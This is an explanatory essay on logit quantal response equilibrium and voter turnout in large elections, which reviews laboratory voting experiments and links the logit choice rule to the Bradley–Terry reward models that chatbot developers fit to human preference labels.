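# Logit quantal response, election turnout and the noise in human preference labels

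## The turnout puzzle, preference labels and the logit choice rule

Logit quantal response equilibrium, introduced by the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, is a model of games in which people make errors, but make an error less often the more they lose by it. It predicts that many people will vote in a very large election even if they care only about their own benefit and have almost no chance of deciding the result. The model's formula, the logit choice rule, is older than the model and is also used in artificial intelligence. Chatbot developers ask people, known as raters, to compare two answers and record which is better. The developers usually use the logit rule to turn those records into a numerical score for any answer.

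### The calculus of voting

The economist Anthony Downs asked in 1957 what a citizen gains by voting. Gordon Tullock, and then William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, developed his answer into the "calculus of voting". Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, state it as a simple test. A citizen votes if

pB + D ≥ c

and abstains otherwise. Here p is the pivot probability, the chance that one person's vote makes or breaks a tie. B is the benefit to the citizen if the preferred side wins, and c is the cost of voting in time and trouble. D is whatever the citizen gets from taking part regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of doing a civic duty. The term pB is the instrumental motive for voting and D the expressive one. (Strictly, making or breaking a tie moves the result only halfway between losing and winning, so later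 models use B/2. Nothing here turns on the half.)

The trouble is that p is tiny. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. They multiplied the chance that the voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the chance of a tie in that state. In the four states where a vote was most likely to be decisive, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. For someone who would pay $10,000 to see the right candidate win, pB at the average odds is a sixtieth of a cent. B would have to be $300 million to justify a trip that takes $5 worth of time.

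Even so, 49 percent of eligible Americans voted in the November 2026 midterms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). The League of Women Voters (2026) cites a preliminary count of about 124.3 million ballots. The 2008 odds do not apply directly to a midterm, which consists of separate contests, some of them small, but p is still tiny in any statewide race.

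The obvious solution is the duty term, D. If people value doing their duty more than avoiding the trip, they vote, and p hardly matters. Critics objected that this makes voting rational by definition, because anyone who votes must have had a large enough D. Ordeshook (2006), looking back on his paper with Riker, replied that nobody calls it a tautology when hunger explains why a person walks into a restaurant, so a private motive for voting should be no more suspect. The comparison is fair up to a point, but there is evidence of hunger apart from the visit to the restaurant. D needs the same kind of independent evidence before it can explain why turnout is 49 percent rather than 20 or 80.

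If nearly everyone stayed at home, one vote might well settle the election and voting would be worth the trip, but it would stop being worth it if everyone reasoned that way and turned out. In the early theory, p was a given number that shrinks as the electorate grows. In later "pivotal-voter" models, it is calculated from how many other people vote, which in turn depends on what those people think p is.

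### From a comparison to a reward model

Much of what people want from an AI system has no single correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. A reader can say which poem is better without being able to write either.

To collect such judgements at scale, a developer typically contracts with a data vendor, agrees on written instructions for the raters, and sends prompts with candidate answers. Lambert estimates that a typical contract costs about $500,000 and that much of the early batches is thrown out while the two sides work out what they want. The form of the question varies. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the rater had to lean one way. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. Some products collect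 only a thumbs up or down. Almost every developer then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only a record of which answer won.

One pair of answers in the lecture is about the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The rater picks B, so the preference label is "B over A."

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. Before training, r(A) and r(B) might be equal. A label preferring B is evidence that r(B) should be higher, so training adjusts the model's parameters to raise r(B) relative to r(A), and does the same for many other pairs. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. How far one label should move the scores depends on how noisy labels are. One label would settle the order of a pair if raters never erred, but would carry no information if they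 chose at random. The logit rule is the standard assumption between these extremes.

### The logit choice rule

The idea of partly random choice comes from psychology. L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 built models for experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, write that choices tracked the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. Luce's simplest rule makes the chance of choosing an option equal to its share of the total value. With options worth 1 and 2, people choose the better one two times in three. The rule fails if values can be negative. Adding 10 to both options also lowers the chance of choosing the better one to 12/23, or about 52%, though it ought to change nothing.

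Exponentials cure both problems. Replace each value u by exp(λu), and the chance of choosing A over B becomes

exp(λu(A)) / (exp(λu(A)) + exp(λu(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(A) − u(B)))).

This is the logit choice rule. The probabilities depend only on the difference in value between the two options, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The parameter λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ goes to infinity the error rate goes to 0. In between, the chooser sometimes picks the worse option, but less often as the gap in value grows. At λ = 1, a gap of 0 gives each option a probability of 0.5. With a gap of 1, the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731, so the chooser picks the worse one about 27 times in 100. With a gap of 3, the probability is 0.953, and the error rate falls below 5 in 100.

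Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had used the same rule for pairwise comparisons in 1952. They started from a record of which item beat which and looked for the values that made the record most likely. Developers train reward models the same way. Lambert writes the Bradley–Terry model with r in place of u and λ set to 1. If r(B) is one unit above r(A) for the two Paris answers, the model predicts that 73 labels in 100 will favour B. If 95 in 100 do, the gap should be about 3. Fixing λ at 1 does not worsen the fit, because choices can be used to estimate only the product of precision and value gap. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Koyejo notes that "utility" in choice models is called "reward" in reinforcement learning.

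So far this is just a convenient curve. Daniel McFadden gave it an economic foundation in work that earned him a share of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. Suppose the chooser's value for each option is u plus a random shock ε/λ, and the chooser simply takes the option with the higher total. Then A wins if

ε(B) − ε(A) < λ(u(A) − u(B)).

Let d be the right-hand side. McFadden assumed the shocks were independent draws from the type-I extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, for which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). If ε(A) equals x, A wins when the shock to B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣe⁻ᵈ). Averaging this probability over all x, weighted by the Gumbel density e⁻ˣexp(−e⁻ˣ), and substituting t = e⁻ˣ gives the integral of exp(−t(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) from t = 0 to infinity. This integral equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is the logit rule. Lecture notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical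 university, state the general result that the difference between two independent extreme-value shocks of equal scale follows the logistic distribution.

The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) reports that McFadden also proved a converse, that the logit formula implies extreme-value shocks. The requirement is looser for a choice between two options, because only the difference between the shocks matters. Normally distributed shocks give a very similar S-shaped curve, the probit.

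Assuming independent shocks causes a problem when there are more than two options, because the odds between any two stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose raters split evenly between answers A and B, and someone adds a near copy of B. The logit rule gives each answer a third, but common sense suggests that A should keep its half while the two copies share the rest. Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's model in 1960, according to the scientific background to McFadden's award on the Nobel Prize (2018) website. McFadden later built more general models that relax the assumption.

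### Mistake or unseen motive

The derivation does not specify what the shock represents. Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce treated choice as inherently probabilistic, so the same person facing the same pair will sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. If u is what the person really values, choosing the option with lower u is a mistake. In McFadden's version, people always choose the option they like best, and their choices look random because the analyst cannot observe every taste and circumstance. His account in Access Magazine starts from a distribution of tastes in the population. The options' attributes determine the point in that distribution at which people switch from one option to the other.

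Suppose 100 raters label the Paris pair and 73 choose B. On the first reading, B may be better by every rater's own standards, and 27 raters made a mistake. On the second, those 27 prefer short answers and chose accordingly. The same curve fits both explanations, but a developer would want to correct a mistake and might well want to respect a taste. Lambert lists tone, format, length, the rater's culture and even the interface among the things a single reward score has to account for, so it is hard to attribute all 27 choices to carelessness.

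Voting has the same ambiguity. Someone with no sense of duty might vote even though c is far above pB. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may have had a friend going too and a pleasant walk. In the second case, the shock is really a private D that the analyst left out. Merlo and Palfrey adopt this second reading, with taste shocks that the voter knows but the researcher and other voters can't observe. Goeree and colleagues allow for both readings, and note that economists more commonly interpret the shocks as unobserved variables.

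### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit rule alone covers a person choosing between two options of fixed value. In an election, the value of voting depends on what others do, and their choices are noisy too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) handles this with the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which everyone chooses by a noisy rule such as logit and has correct beliefs about the others' choice probabilities. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that when its choice probabilities are used as beliefs, the rule produces the same probabilities. As the noise goes to zero, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

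Goeree and colleagues illustrate it with the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players each choose to yield or insist. If only one yields, that player earns 2 and the other earns 6. If both make the same choice, both earn nothing. Let p now be the chance that the other player yields. Yielding earns 2(1 − p) on average and insisting earns 6p, so the advantage of yielding is 2 − 8p. Without noise, the only equilibrium in which both players yield with the same probability has p = 0.25, where the advantage is zero.

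Now let both players follow the logit rule with λ = 0.4. A player who expects the other to yield half the time sees an advantage of −2 and yields with probability 0.31. But if both players reason this way, the belief of one half was wrong. Correct it to 0.31, and the probability of yielding jumps to 0.45, so 0.31 was wrong too. The guesses keep overshooting, by less each time, and settle where belief and behaviour agree:

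p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4(2 − 8p))),

which holds at p ≈ 0.39. In a 1989 experiment with these payoffs, Cooper and colleagues observed a rate of 0.37, much nearer to this than to 0.25. Goeree and colleagues used the same λ for a prisoner's dilemma experiment, though they caution that a precision which suits one experiment need not suit another.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that QRE can fit any data if the shocks may take any form. Goeree and colleagues answer that requiring the shocks to be independent and drawn from one common distribution removes most of that freedom. In this game, this restriction keeps p between 0.25 and 0.5 whatever the precision, so an observed rate of 0.15 would have counted against the model. Their defence depends on the assumption about the shocks, which is an assumption about people and may not hold in every setting.

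In the turnout game, the pivot probability and the number of people who vote determine each other. Under the logit rule, some people still vote however small that probability becomes. A single preference label likewise barely affects the finished system, and developers model raters' choices with the same formula. The question is whether the theory that explains why people with almost no influence still vote can also explain how carefully raters label, and whether raters' errors follow the pattern the formula requires.

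## How logit quantal response produces turnout in very large elections

### A voting game with private costs

Suppose 1,000 people split evenly between two candidates, everyone knows this, and everyone expects all the others to vote. Staying at home would turn a tie into a defeat, so each person has a reason to vote. Early game-theoretic models of turnout had equilibria like this one, in which many people vote even when the cost is high. A little doubt is enough to eliminate these equilibria, because nobody can be sure of a tie if some people might be ill or might secretly prefer the other candidate. *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1985) added doubt about other people's costs and preferences, and found that in a large electorate only people with negligible or negative net costs vote. (A net cost is negative when someone enjoys voting more than they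 mind the trip.) This is still the standard result, and *On Condorcet’s Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) restates it in much the same terms.

Merlo and Palfrey add logit noise to a simple version of this game with two parties, A and B. Each voter gets 1 if their own party's candidate wins, 0 if the other candidate wins and ½ if there is a tie. Voting has a cost c, which varies from person to person. Each voter knows their own cost and the distribution of costs, but not anyone else's cost. Voters decide at the same time whether to vote for their own party or abstain. The game excludes votes for the other party, although a confused voter might cast one.

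Let π be the pivot probability, so that p can stand for turnout. A vote that makes or breaks a tie gains the voter ½, so a vote is worth π/2 on average. Without noise, people vote only if c is below that. Under the logit rule, the sharp cutoff becomes a slope:

P(vote | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(c − π/2))).

Someone whose cost is exactly π/2 votes half the time.

To calculate π for a member of party A, let X be the number of votes from the rest of party A and Y the number from party B. Then

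π = Pr(X = Y) + Pr(X = Y − 1).

The first term is the chance of a tie that this voter can break, and the second is the chance that A is one vote behind. X and Y are binomial counts that depend on the two parties' turnout rates. Each rate is the average of P(vote | c) over all possible costs. An equilibrium is a pair of turnout rates whose pivot probabilities lead back to the same rates.

In an example with 100 voters split equally between two parties, voting costs are spread uniformly between 0 and 0.55, and λ is 4.05, a value that Merlo and Palfrey estimated from laboratory elections. For equal parties of this size or larger, π is close to 0.8/√(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of voters. If voters expect half the others to turn out, π is 0.16, and about 33 percent of them vote. If they expect 33 percent instead, π rises to 0.17 and turnout stays at about 33 percent, which is the logit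 equilibrium because expected and actual turnout match. Without noise, equilibrium turnout would be 19 percent.

### Letting the electorate grow

As the electorate grows, π goes to zero, even if the two parties are exactly equal. In this example it is below 0.002 with a million voters. If one party is clearly larger, π falls much faster. Either way, the logit response approaches

P(vote | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(λc)),

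which is above zero for any finite cost and precision. At λ = 4.05, someone with no cost votes half the time, someone with a cost of 0.275 about one time in four, and someone with a cost of 0.55 about one time in ten. None of them has any real prospect of changing the result.

Limiting turnout is the average of this probability over the distribution of costs. If costs are uniform between 0 and C, it is

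(1/C) ∫ dc / (1 + exp(λc)), from c = 0 to c = C.

The integrand equals 1 − exp(λc)/(1 + exp(λc)), and its antiderivative is c − ln(1 + exp(λc))/λ. Taking the difference between the two ends and dividing by C gives

limiting turnout = 1 − ln((1 + exp(λC))/2) / (λC).

With C = 0.55 and λ = 4.05, λC is about 2.23 and limiting turnout is 27 percent. The table compares the two equilibria for electorates of different sizes, with two equal parties and the same costs throughout.

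| Number of voters | Turnout without noise | Turnout with λ = 4.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 70% |
| 10 | 45% | 47% |
| 100 | 19% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 27% |
| No limit | 0% | 27% |

With 100 voters, the chance of changing the result raises turnout about 6 percentage points above what noise alone would produce, but with a million voters it raises turnout by less than a tenth of a point.

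Limiting turnout falls as voters' choices become more precise. At λ = 20, λC is 11 and limiting turnout is about 6 percent. When λC is this large, the formula is close to ln 2/(λC), so doubling λ roughly halves turnout. Turnout goes to zero as λ goes to infinity, which is Palfrey and Rosenthal's result, and to one half as λ goes to zero, because everyone then chooses at random between voting and abstaining.

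One half is also the maximum turnout if all costs are positive. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* cites turnout of about 52 to 62 percent in US presidential elections over the past 90 years. No value of λ in this formula can produce turnout that high unless some people have negative net costs, which means bringing back the duty term D. Even then, noise means that people with negative net costs will sometimes fail to vote, as Merlo and Palfrey note.

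### Why noise pulls turnout towards one half

In the table, noise lowers turnout in the smallest electorate and raises it in the large ones. Goeree and Holt (2005) explain this pattern in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* with a graph that applies to many games in which people choose whether to take part. The horizontal axis is p, the probability that each person takes part, and the vertical axis is a payoff.

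The graph has two lines. The first shows the advantage of taking part over staying out when everyone else takes part with probability p. If taking part becomes less worthwhile as more people do it, this line slopes down, and the equilibrium without noise is where it crosses zero. The second line shows the advantage at which a noisy chooser takes part with probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p))/λ for the logit rule. It rises from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, and crosses zero at one half because people with nothing to gain either way are equally likely to take part or stay out. The QRE is where the two lines meet.

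Suppose the first line crosses zero at p = 0.1. The second line is still well below zero there, so the two meet further to the right, before one half. If the first line crosses at 0.9, they meet to the left of that point. More noise makes the second line steeper around the middle and brings the meeting point closer to one half. Goeree and Holt show that when the first line slopes down, the QRE lies between the noiseless equilibrium and one half for any amount of noise and any common distribution of the shocks, as it does in the battle of the sexes.

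For voting, the first line is U-shaped, because a vote is certain to matter if nobody else votes and also, when the parties are the same size, if everybody else does. Goeree and Holt draw this line for two groups of six, with a prize of 2.5 for winning and a cost of 1 for everyone. It crosses zero at turnouts of 5 and 95 percent. They choose a noise level equivalent to λ = 1.25 to match the early rounds of an experiment with these payoffs, and the two lines then meet at a turnout of about 37 percent.

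With private costs, nearly everyone in a large election has a cost above π/2, so nearly all the errors are votes by people who would do better to stay at home. In an election with only two voters, one in each party, a vote always makes or breaks a tie, so π/2 is ½. Of the costs between 0 and 0.55, 91 percent are below that, so most of the errors are failures to vote, and turnout drops to 70 percent. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, observed both under-voting in small laboratory electorates and over-voting in large ones.

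The "volunteer's dilemma" has the same structure without the two parties. Everyone in a group gets a benefit if at least one person pays a cost, and in a large group one more volunteer is almost certainly redundant. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50, under 1 percent of people volunteer in the noiseless equilibrium for a group of 101. Goeree and Holt report that 35 percent did in an experiment by Axel Franzen. The logit rule can explain a rate like that for the same reason it can explain turnout. But noise may not be the whole explanation, because 58 percent volunteered in groups of three, where the noiseless prediction is 29 percent and noise can't raise it above 50. Unless the excess was due to sampling chance, some people wanted to volunteer, and that preference probably accounts for part of the 35 percent too.

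### What the result needs

The large-election result depends on where the noise enters. In the logit model, the shocks apply directly to the acts of voting and staying at home, so they don't shrink as the electorate grows. If people instead chose precisely but misjudged how much they care who wins, valuing a win at 1 + ε, a vote would be worth (π/2)(1 + ε), and the error would shrink along with π. With a pivot probability of one in a million, someone with a voting cost of 0.1 would have to value a win at about 200,000 times its true worth before voting seemed worthwhile. Turnout would again go to zero. Noise in the choice between candidates, which McKelvey and Patty have modelled, doesn't produce turnout either.

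It is therefore hard to claim that the logit model produces turnout without assuming a sense of duty. Goeree and Holt point out that adding a random shock to each person's cost of voting, as Palfrey and Rosenthal did in 1985, gives an equilibrium mathematically equivalent to a QRE. The two results are consistent because, once the shocks count as part of the cost, a fraction 1/(1 + exp(λc)) of the people with basic cost c have a negative net cost, and these people keep voting in Palfrey and Rosenthal's large electorate. Some people always have a negative net cost because logit shocks have no upper bound.

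Here too, the shocks may be mistakes or unseen motives. Goeree and Holt give the example of a sense of citizen duty that varies between people and over time. *QRE, NSNX and the Paradox of Voting* (Margolis, 2008) makes a related objection to Levine and Palfrey's account of large elections. If people balance self-interest against social motivation, as Margolis proposes, a QRE might merely mirror the effects. Margolis argues that an experiment with suitably varied parameters could distinguish the two explanations. The formula produces turnout without assuming altruism, but until someone runs such an experiment, we can conclude that voters don't need altruism only by assuming that the shocks are mistakes.

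For turnout to stay above zero, the precision λ must also not rise without limit as the electorate N grows. This assumption is reasonable, because someone who votes by mistake loses c − π/2, which is practically c in any large election. The loss is about the same with a billion voters as with a million, so people have no more reason to avoid the mistake.

Finally, costs must be moderate compared with the noise. If C were 5.5 instead of 0.55, limiting turnout at λ = 4.05 would be only 3 percent. This condition is troublesome because λ has units. The estimate of 4.05 is per unit of benefit, with winning worth 1. For the earlier citizen, who would pay $10,000 for the right result and whose trip costs $5, a λ of 4.05 per $10,000 makes λc 0.002, and the chance of voting is almost exactly one half. If λ is 4.05 per dollar, λc is about 20, and the chance of voting is less than one in 600 million.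 The logit rule does not determine which conversion is right. A real turnout of 49 percent is weak evidence for the theory, since any λ small enough to make the cost of voting unimportant would give a figure near one half.

### Stakes, closeness and the altruistic alternative

In the large-election limit, turnout does not depend on the stakes. If winning is worth B instead of 1, a vote is worth πB/2, which still goes to zero for any fixed B. With λ fixed in dollars, a presidential election would have the same limiting turnout as an election for county coroner if voting cost the same in both. Closeness does not affect the limit either, because π goes to zero whether the race is tied or lopsided. If the two parties face the same costs, their turnout rates also become equal.

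This does not fit the empirical work cited in *Altruism and Voting* (Evren 2012), which finds that turnout rises when a race is close and when voters think it important. Someone defending the logit account could add the assumption that λ falls as the stakes rise, so that $5 matters less to people in an important election. Turnout would then depend on the stakes, but still not on closeness.

Evren keeps the instrumental motive alive by making some voters altruistic. An altruist believes that the right candidate would bring a benefit u to every citizen, and gives each other person's payoff a weight ψ between 0 and 1. With n other people, the altruist votes if

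u(1 + ψn)P > c,

where P is the chance that the vote changes the winner. Selfish people stay at home. The value of winning now grows in proportion to the population, so turnout depends on how fast P shrinks.

If everyone knows what fraction of each side is altruistic, P usually falls too fast to sustain turnout. When the larger side also has the larger expected vote, the law of large numbers makes a tie exponentially unlikely as n grows. Multiplying by n can't make up for that, so turnout goes to zero despite the altruism. If the sides are perfectly balanced, P falls only as 1/√n and the value of voting grows without bound, but a normal election resembles neither case.

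Evren therefore assumes that nobody knows the fractions of altruists. One side may have many more than expected, so the final margin could fall anywhere in a wide range. The number of possible margins grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a tie is of order 1/n. Multiplying this chance by ψn gives a positive number that does not depend on the size of the population.

Suppose u is $1,000, ψ is 0.001 and there are 100 million other citizens. A win is then worth about $100 million to the altruist. Gelman, Silver and Edlin found that a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote in 2008 was at best one in 10 million in any state. At that chance, voting is worth $10 to the altruist. If the population doubled, a win would be worth twice as much and the chance would halve, so voting would still be worth $10.

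P remains part of the decision however large the electorate, so Evren's model produces the effects missing from the logit limit. Under its symmetry assumptions, expected turnout rises as u increases and as the two sides become closer in size, until everyone willing to vote is voting. Supporters of the smaller side also vote at a higher rate. Their side can come close to winning only if an unusually large share of its supporters are altruists. An altruist on that side treats their own altruism as slight evidence that this share is large, and so sees a slightly better chance of being decisive.

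The drawback is that someone who values a win at $100 million should be willing to make enormous sacrifices to secure one. Evren acknowledges this problem and offers another reading, in which people get a fixed private reward for doing whatever is best given their concern for others. This limits the sacrifice to the size of the reward. It also brings back a version of D, although voting now earns the reward only when the expected benefit to others justifies the trip.

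## Laboratory elections, and whether altruism adds anything

Logit noise and altruism can both produce high turnout in an election of any size, so we can't tell from the turnout of a real election which one produced it. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each voter's value of winning and cost of voting, which only the voter knows in a real election.

### Turnout with up to 51 voters

In Levine and Palfrey's experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, a computer randomly split the subjects into two parties for each election. Members of the winning party earned 105 points each, members of the losing party earned 5, and everyone earned 55 in a tie. Each subject also saw a private bonus of 0 to 55 points, which they received only if they abstained, so the cost of voting was the lost bonus. As a fraction of the 100-point difference between winning and losing, that cost ranged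 from 0 to 0.55. The subjects read nothing about voting, winning or losing. They chose between X and Y, and the group with more Xs got the higher payoff.

The electorates had 3, 9, 27 or 51 members. The larger party had one more member than the smaller in a toss-up and twice as many in a landslide. The table shows the turnout that Merlo and Palfrey report for the three larger electorate sizes, next to the equilibrium turnout of the two-party game with and without noise. Levine and Palfrey's own estimate of λ was 7.

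| Voters | Party sizes | Observed turnout | Equilibrium without noise | Equilibrium with λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 and 6 | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| 9 | 4 and 5 | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| 27 | 9 and 18 | 31% | 24% | 28% |
| 27 | 13 and 14 | 37% | 30% | 35% |
| 51 | 17 and 34 | 29% | 18% | 23% |
| 51 | 25 and 26 | 38% | 24% | 30% |

The pivotal-voter model, with or without noise, predicts that turnout will fall as the electorate grows, rise when the race is close, and be higher in the smaller party. The subjects almost always behaved this way. In landslides with 27 voters, for example, 38 percent of the smaller party voted, compared with 28 percent of the larger one.

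The turnout levels fit less well. With nine voters, turnout was close to the noiseless equilibrium. With 51, it was 11 to 14 points above that equilibrium, and noise at λ = 7 accounts for less than half of the gap. A single λ has to fit both overall turnout and how quickly voting falls as its cost rises. Lowering λ would bring predicted turnout closer to the data, but it would also make predicted voting less sensitive to cost. At λ = 7, someone whose cost is 0.1 above the break-even point is predicted to vote 33 percent of the time, and someone 0.3 above it 11 percent of the time. At λ = 4, the figures are 40 and 23 percent.

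The size effect also has one exception. In toss-ups, turnout should have dropped by about 5 points between 27 and 51 voters, even with noise, but it didn't drop at all. This may be chance, since there were only 100 toss-ups with 51 voters and the same people voted in many of them. But the exception matters because the claim about very large elections depends on knowing how turnout changes as the electorate grows, and the change from 27 to 51 voters is the largest increase in electorate size in the data.

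### Hiding the costs from the estimation

Merlo and Palfrey used the same elections for a stricter test, leaving out those with three voters because a party with only one member is hardly a group. That left 30,900 decisions. (The numbers of elections they list add up to only 29,100, but their likelihood figures match the higher total.) They then treated the cost of voting as unknown, assuming only that costs were uniform between 0 and some upper bound C, and estimated C along with λ. If a model describes the subjects' motives correctly, its estimate of C should be close to the true value of 0.55.

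They tried four models, all with logit noise. In the instrumental model, people care only about their own earnings. In the altruistic model, they put weight α on their party's total earnings and 1 − α on their own. The expressive model adds a fixed benefit D from voting. In the ethical model, each voter follows the rule that would be best for their party on average if every member followed it. The rule is to vote if the cost of voting is below a cutoff, and the noise is in the choice of cutoff.

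| Model | Estimate of C (true value 0.55) | λ | Added motive | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.573 (0.017) | 4.054 (0.251) | none | −20,132.13 |
| Altruistic | 0.590 (0.021) | 3.961 (0.265) | α = 0.004 (0.004) | −20,131.84 |
| Expressive | 0.837 (0.295) | 4.773 (1.203) | D = 0.132 (0.146) | −20,132.01 |
| Ethical | 5.904 (0.220) | 0.112 (0.010) | none | −20,150.64 |

Standard errors are in brackets. The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed choices are under the model, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. For comparison, a model in which everyone votes with probability 0.37 in every election would have a log-likelihood of about −20,360. The ethical model's λ is not comparable with the others because it applies to the choice of a cutoff.

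Adding altruism improves the log-likelihood by 0.29. An extra parameter has to improve it by about 1.9 to pass the usual 5 percent significance test, so altruism does not significantly improve the fit. The fixed benefit D improves it even less.

The ethical model fails badly because it matches observed turnout only by assuming that voting cost more than ten times what it did. With those inflated costs, it predicts turnout of 44, 36 and 33 percent for the three electorate sizes, against an observed 44, 34 and 33. At the real costs, a party acting for its common good would send most of its members to vote, and only much higher costs bring the model's turnout down to 37 percent.

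Merlo and Palfrey illustrate the effect of this mistake with a government that wants to raise turnout by 10 points by paying voters. The payment should be 0.13 according to the other three models, but 1.43 according to the ethical model. A payment of 1.43 is more than twice the highest real cost of voting, and nearly everyone would vote.

The test of duty is much weaker than the test of the ethical model. Raising D increases turnout and raising C reduces it, so the two can rise together with little effect on the fit. The estimate of D is about half the average cost of voting, but its standard error is larger than the estimate, so the result is compatible with either no sense of duty or a strong one. The same data would have given a more precise estimate of D if C had been fixed at its true value instead of treated as unknown.

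Oddly, largely the same elections also yield a λ of 7 in one paper and 4.05 in the other. Merlo and Palfrey note that the earlier estimate used each subject's actual cost, while theirs ignored it. Their λ therefore only has to match turnout rates, and can take a noisier value that fits the larger electorates. The difference matters for extrapolation because, with laboratory costs, turnout approaches 27 percent as the electorate grows if λ = 4.05, but 17 percent if λ = 7.

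### Practice, beliefs and a taste for upsets

The level of noise can also change during an experiment. Goeree and Holt's example of two parties of six, in which winning paid 2.5 times the cost of voting, comes from a turnout experiment that Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans published in 1996. Turnout fell from around 50 percent to about 25 percent over 20 elections. In a second version, each party's payoff was proportional to its share of the vote, and turnout fell from about 30 to 20 percent.

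Goeree and Holt attribute both the falls in turnout and the narrowing gap between the two versions to a decline in noise as subjects gain experience. For the winner-take-all elections, halving the noise level they chose for the early rounds lowers equilibrium turnout from 37 to 28 percent.

This explains the direction of the change but not the starting point. If half the others vote, a vote costs more than it is worth, so a logit chooser votes less than half the time unless λ is zero. Subjects' beliefs could explain the starting point. With equal parties and these payoffs, everyone voting is also an equilibrium, so subjects who began by expecting high turnout had good reason to vote.

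Großer and Schram (2008) similarly found very high turnout in an experiment when opinion polls showed equal support for the two sides. They report that the logit equilibrium predicts many of their results well, but equal support is again the case in which there can be a second equilibrium where everyone votes. Levine and Palfrey's design avoids this problem because private random voting costs leave only one noiseless equilibrium.

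Quantal response equilibrium also requires voters to have accurate beliefs. John Duffy and Margit Tavits tested this in 2008 by asking laboratory voters how likely a close result was. Their subjects overestimated the chance, though less so with practice. They still voted less often than their stated beliefs justified, even though overestimating the chance should lead to too much voting. Dislike of risk might explain part of this, because voting means a certain cost for an uncertain gain, and that dislike may also have distorted the stated beliefs. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the idea that people vote mainly because they overestimate their own influence.

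The most troublesome results for the logit account come from a replication by Kuo and Wang (2013), *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*. They repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students at National Taiwan University, using the same payoffs and costs. Subjects entered a cutoff before seeing their cost, and the computer voted for them if the cost was no higher than the cutoff, whereas subjects in the original experiment saw their cost and then chose. Each group of nine played 50 toss-ups and 50 landslides.

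| Election and party | Observed turnout | Without noise | With λ = 5.98 | With noise and an underdog bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide, party of 3 | 51.5% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| Landslide, party of 6 | 41.7% | 37.4% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Toss-up, party of 4 | 59.4% | 46.0% | 47.0% | 55.8% |
| Toss-up, party of 5 | 52.0% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 47.8% |

The best-fitting λ of 5.98 raises predicted turnout by 1 to 3 points, but the gap between predicted and observed turnout is 4 to 13 points. A different λ would not fix this, because all four noiseless rates are below one half and noise can raise turnout only as far as one half. Sampling error could explain why two of the observed rates are slightly above 50 percent, but the 59.4 percent rate in toss-ups has a standard error of only 2.4 points.

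Kuo and Wang therefore suggest that people enjoy winning, or even tying, as the underdog. This would be a preference rather than an error, though a different one from altruism or civic duty. They estimate the pleasure at 16.7 points, on top of the 50 points that a decisive vote earns. Adding it greatly improves the fit, and there is some separate evidence for it. After winning or tying in the smaller party, subjects raised their next cutoff in that party by about 4.4 points, while members of the larger party didn't react to a win or tie.

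Having subjects choose a cutoff in advance may have contributed to the high turnout, because this is harder than responding to a known cost. However, neither quizzes nor practice sessions made a consistent difference. Turnout was also above the noiseless level in the practice sessions with ordinary voting, but there were only four such sessions.

In Taiwan, the average cutoff rose with experience by about 0.035 points per round, which over 50 rounds added about 3 percentage points to turnout and took it further from equilibrium. In the Schram and Sonnemans elections, experience had the opposite effect. Citizens vote every year or two and hardly ever learn whether their vote mattered, so anyone applying a laboratory λ to them has to decide which round of which experiment resembles their situation.

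### Error, duty or altruism

The logit shock can be a private sense of duty, so a good logit fit cannot show that people are making mistakes. Duty and error are exactly equivalent as explanations of a single decision, but they should predict different behavior across a range of situations.

When equilibrium turnout without noise is above one half, noise should reduce turnout, while duty and altruism should still raise it. In Levine and Palfrey's three-voter elections, equilibrium turnout without noise is about 64 percent for the two-member party, but Kuo and Wang point out that actual turnout in that party was much lower. Unlike a duty to vote, error can explain this shortfall. At least in an electorate that small, this favours error over the mixture of selfish and social motives that Margolis proposes.

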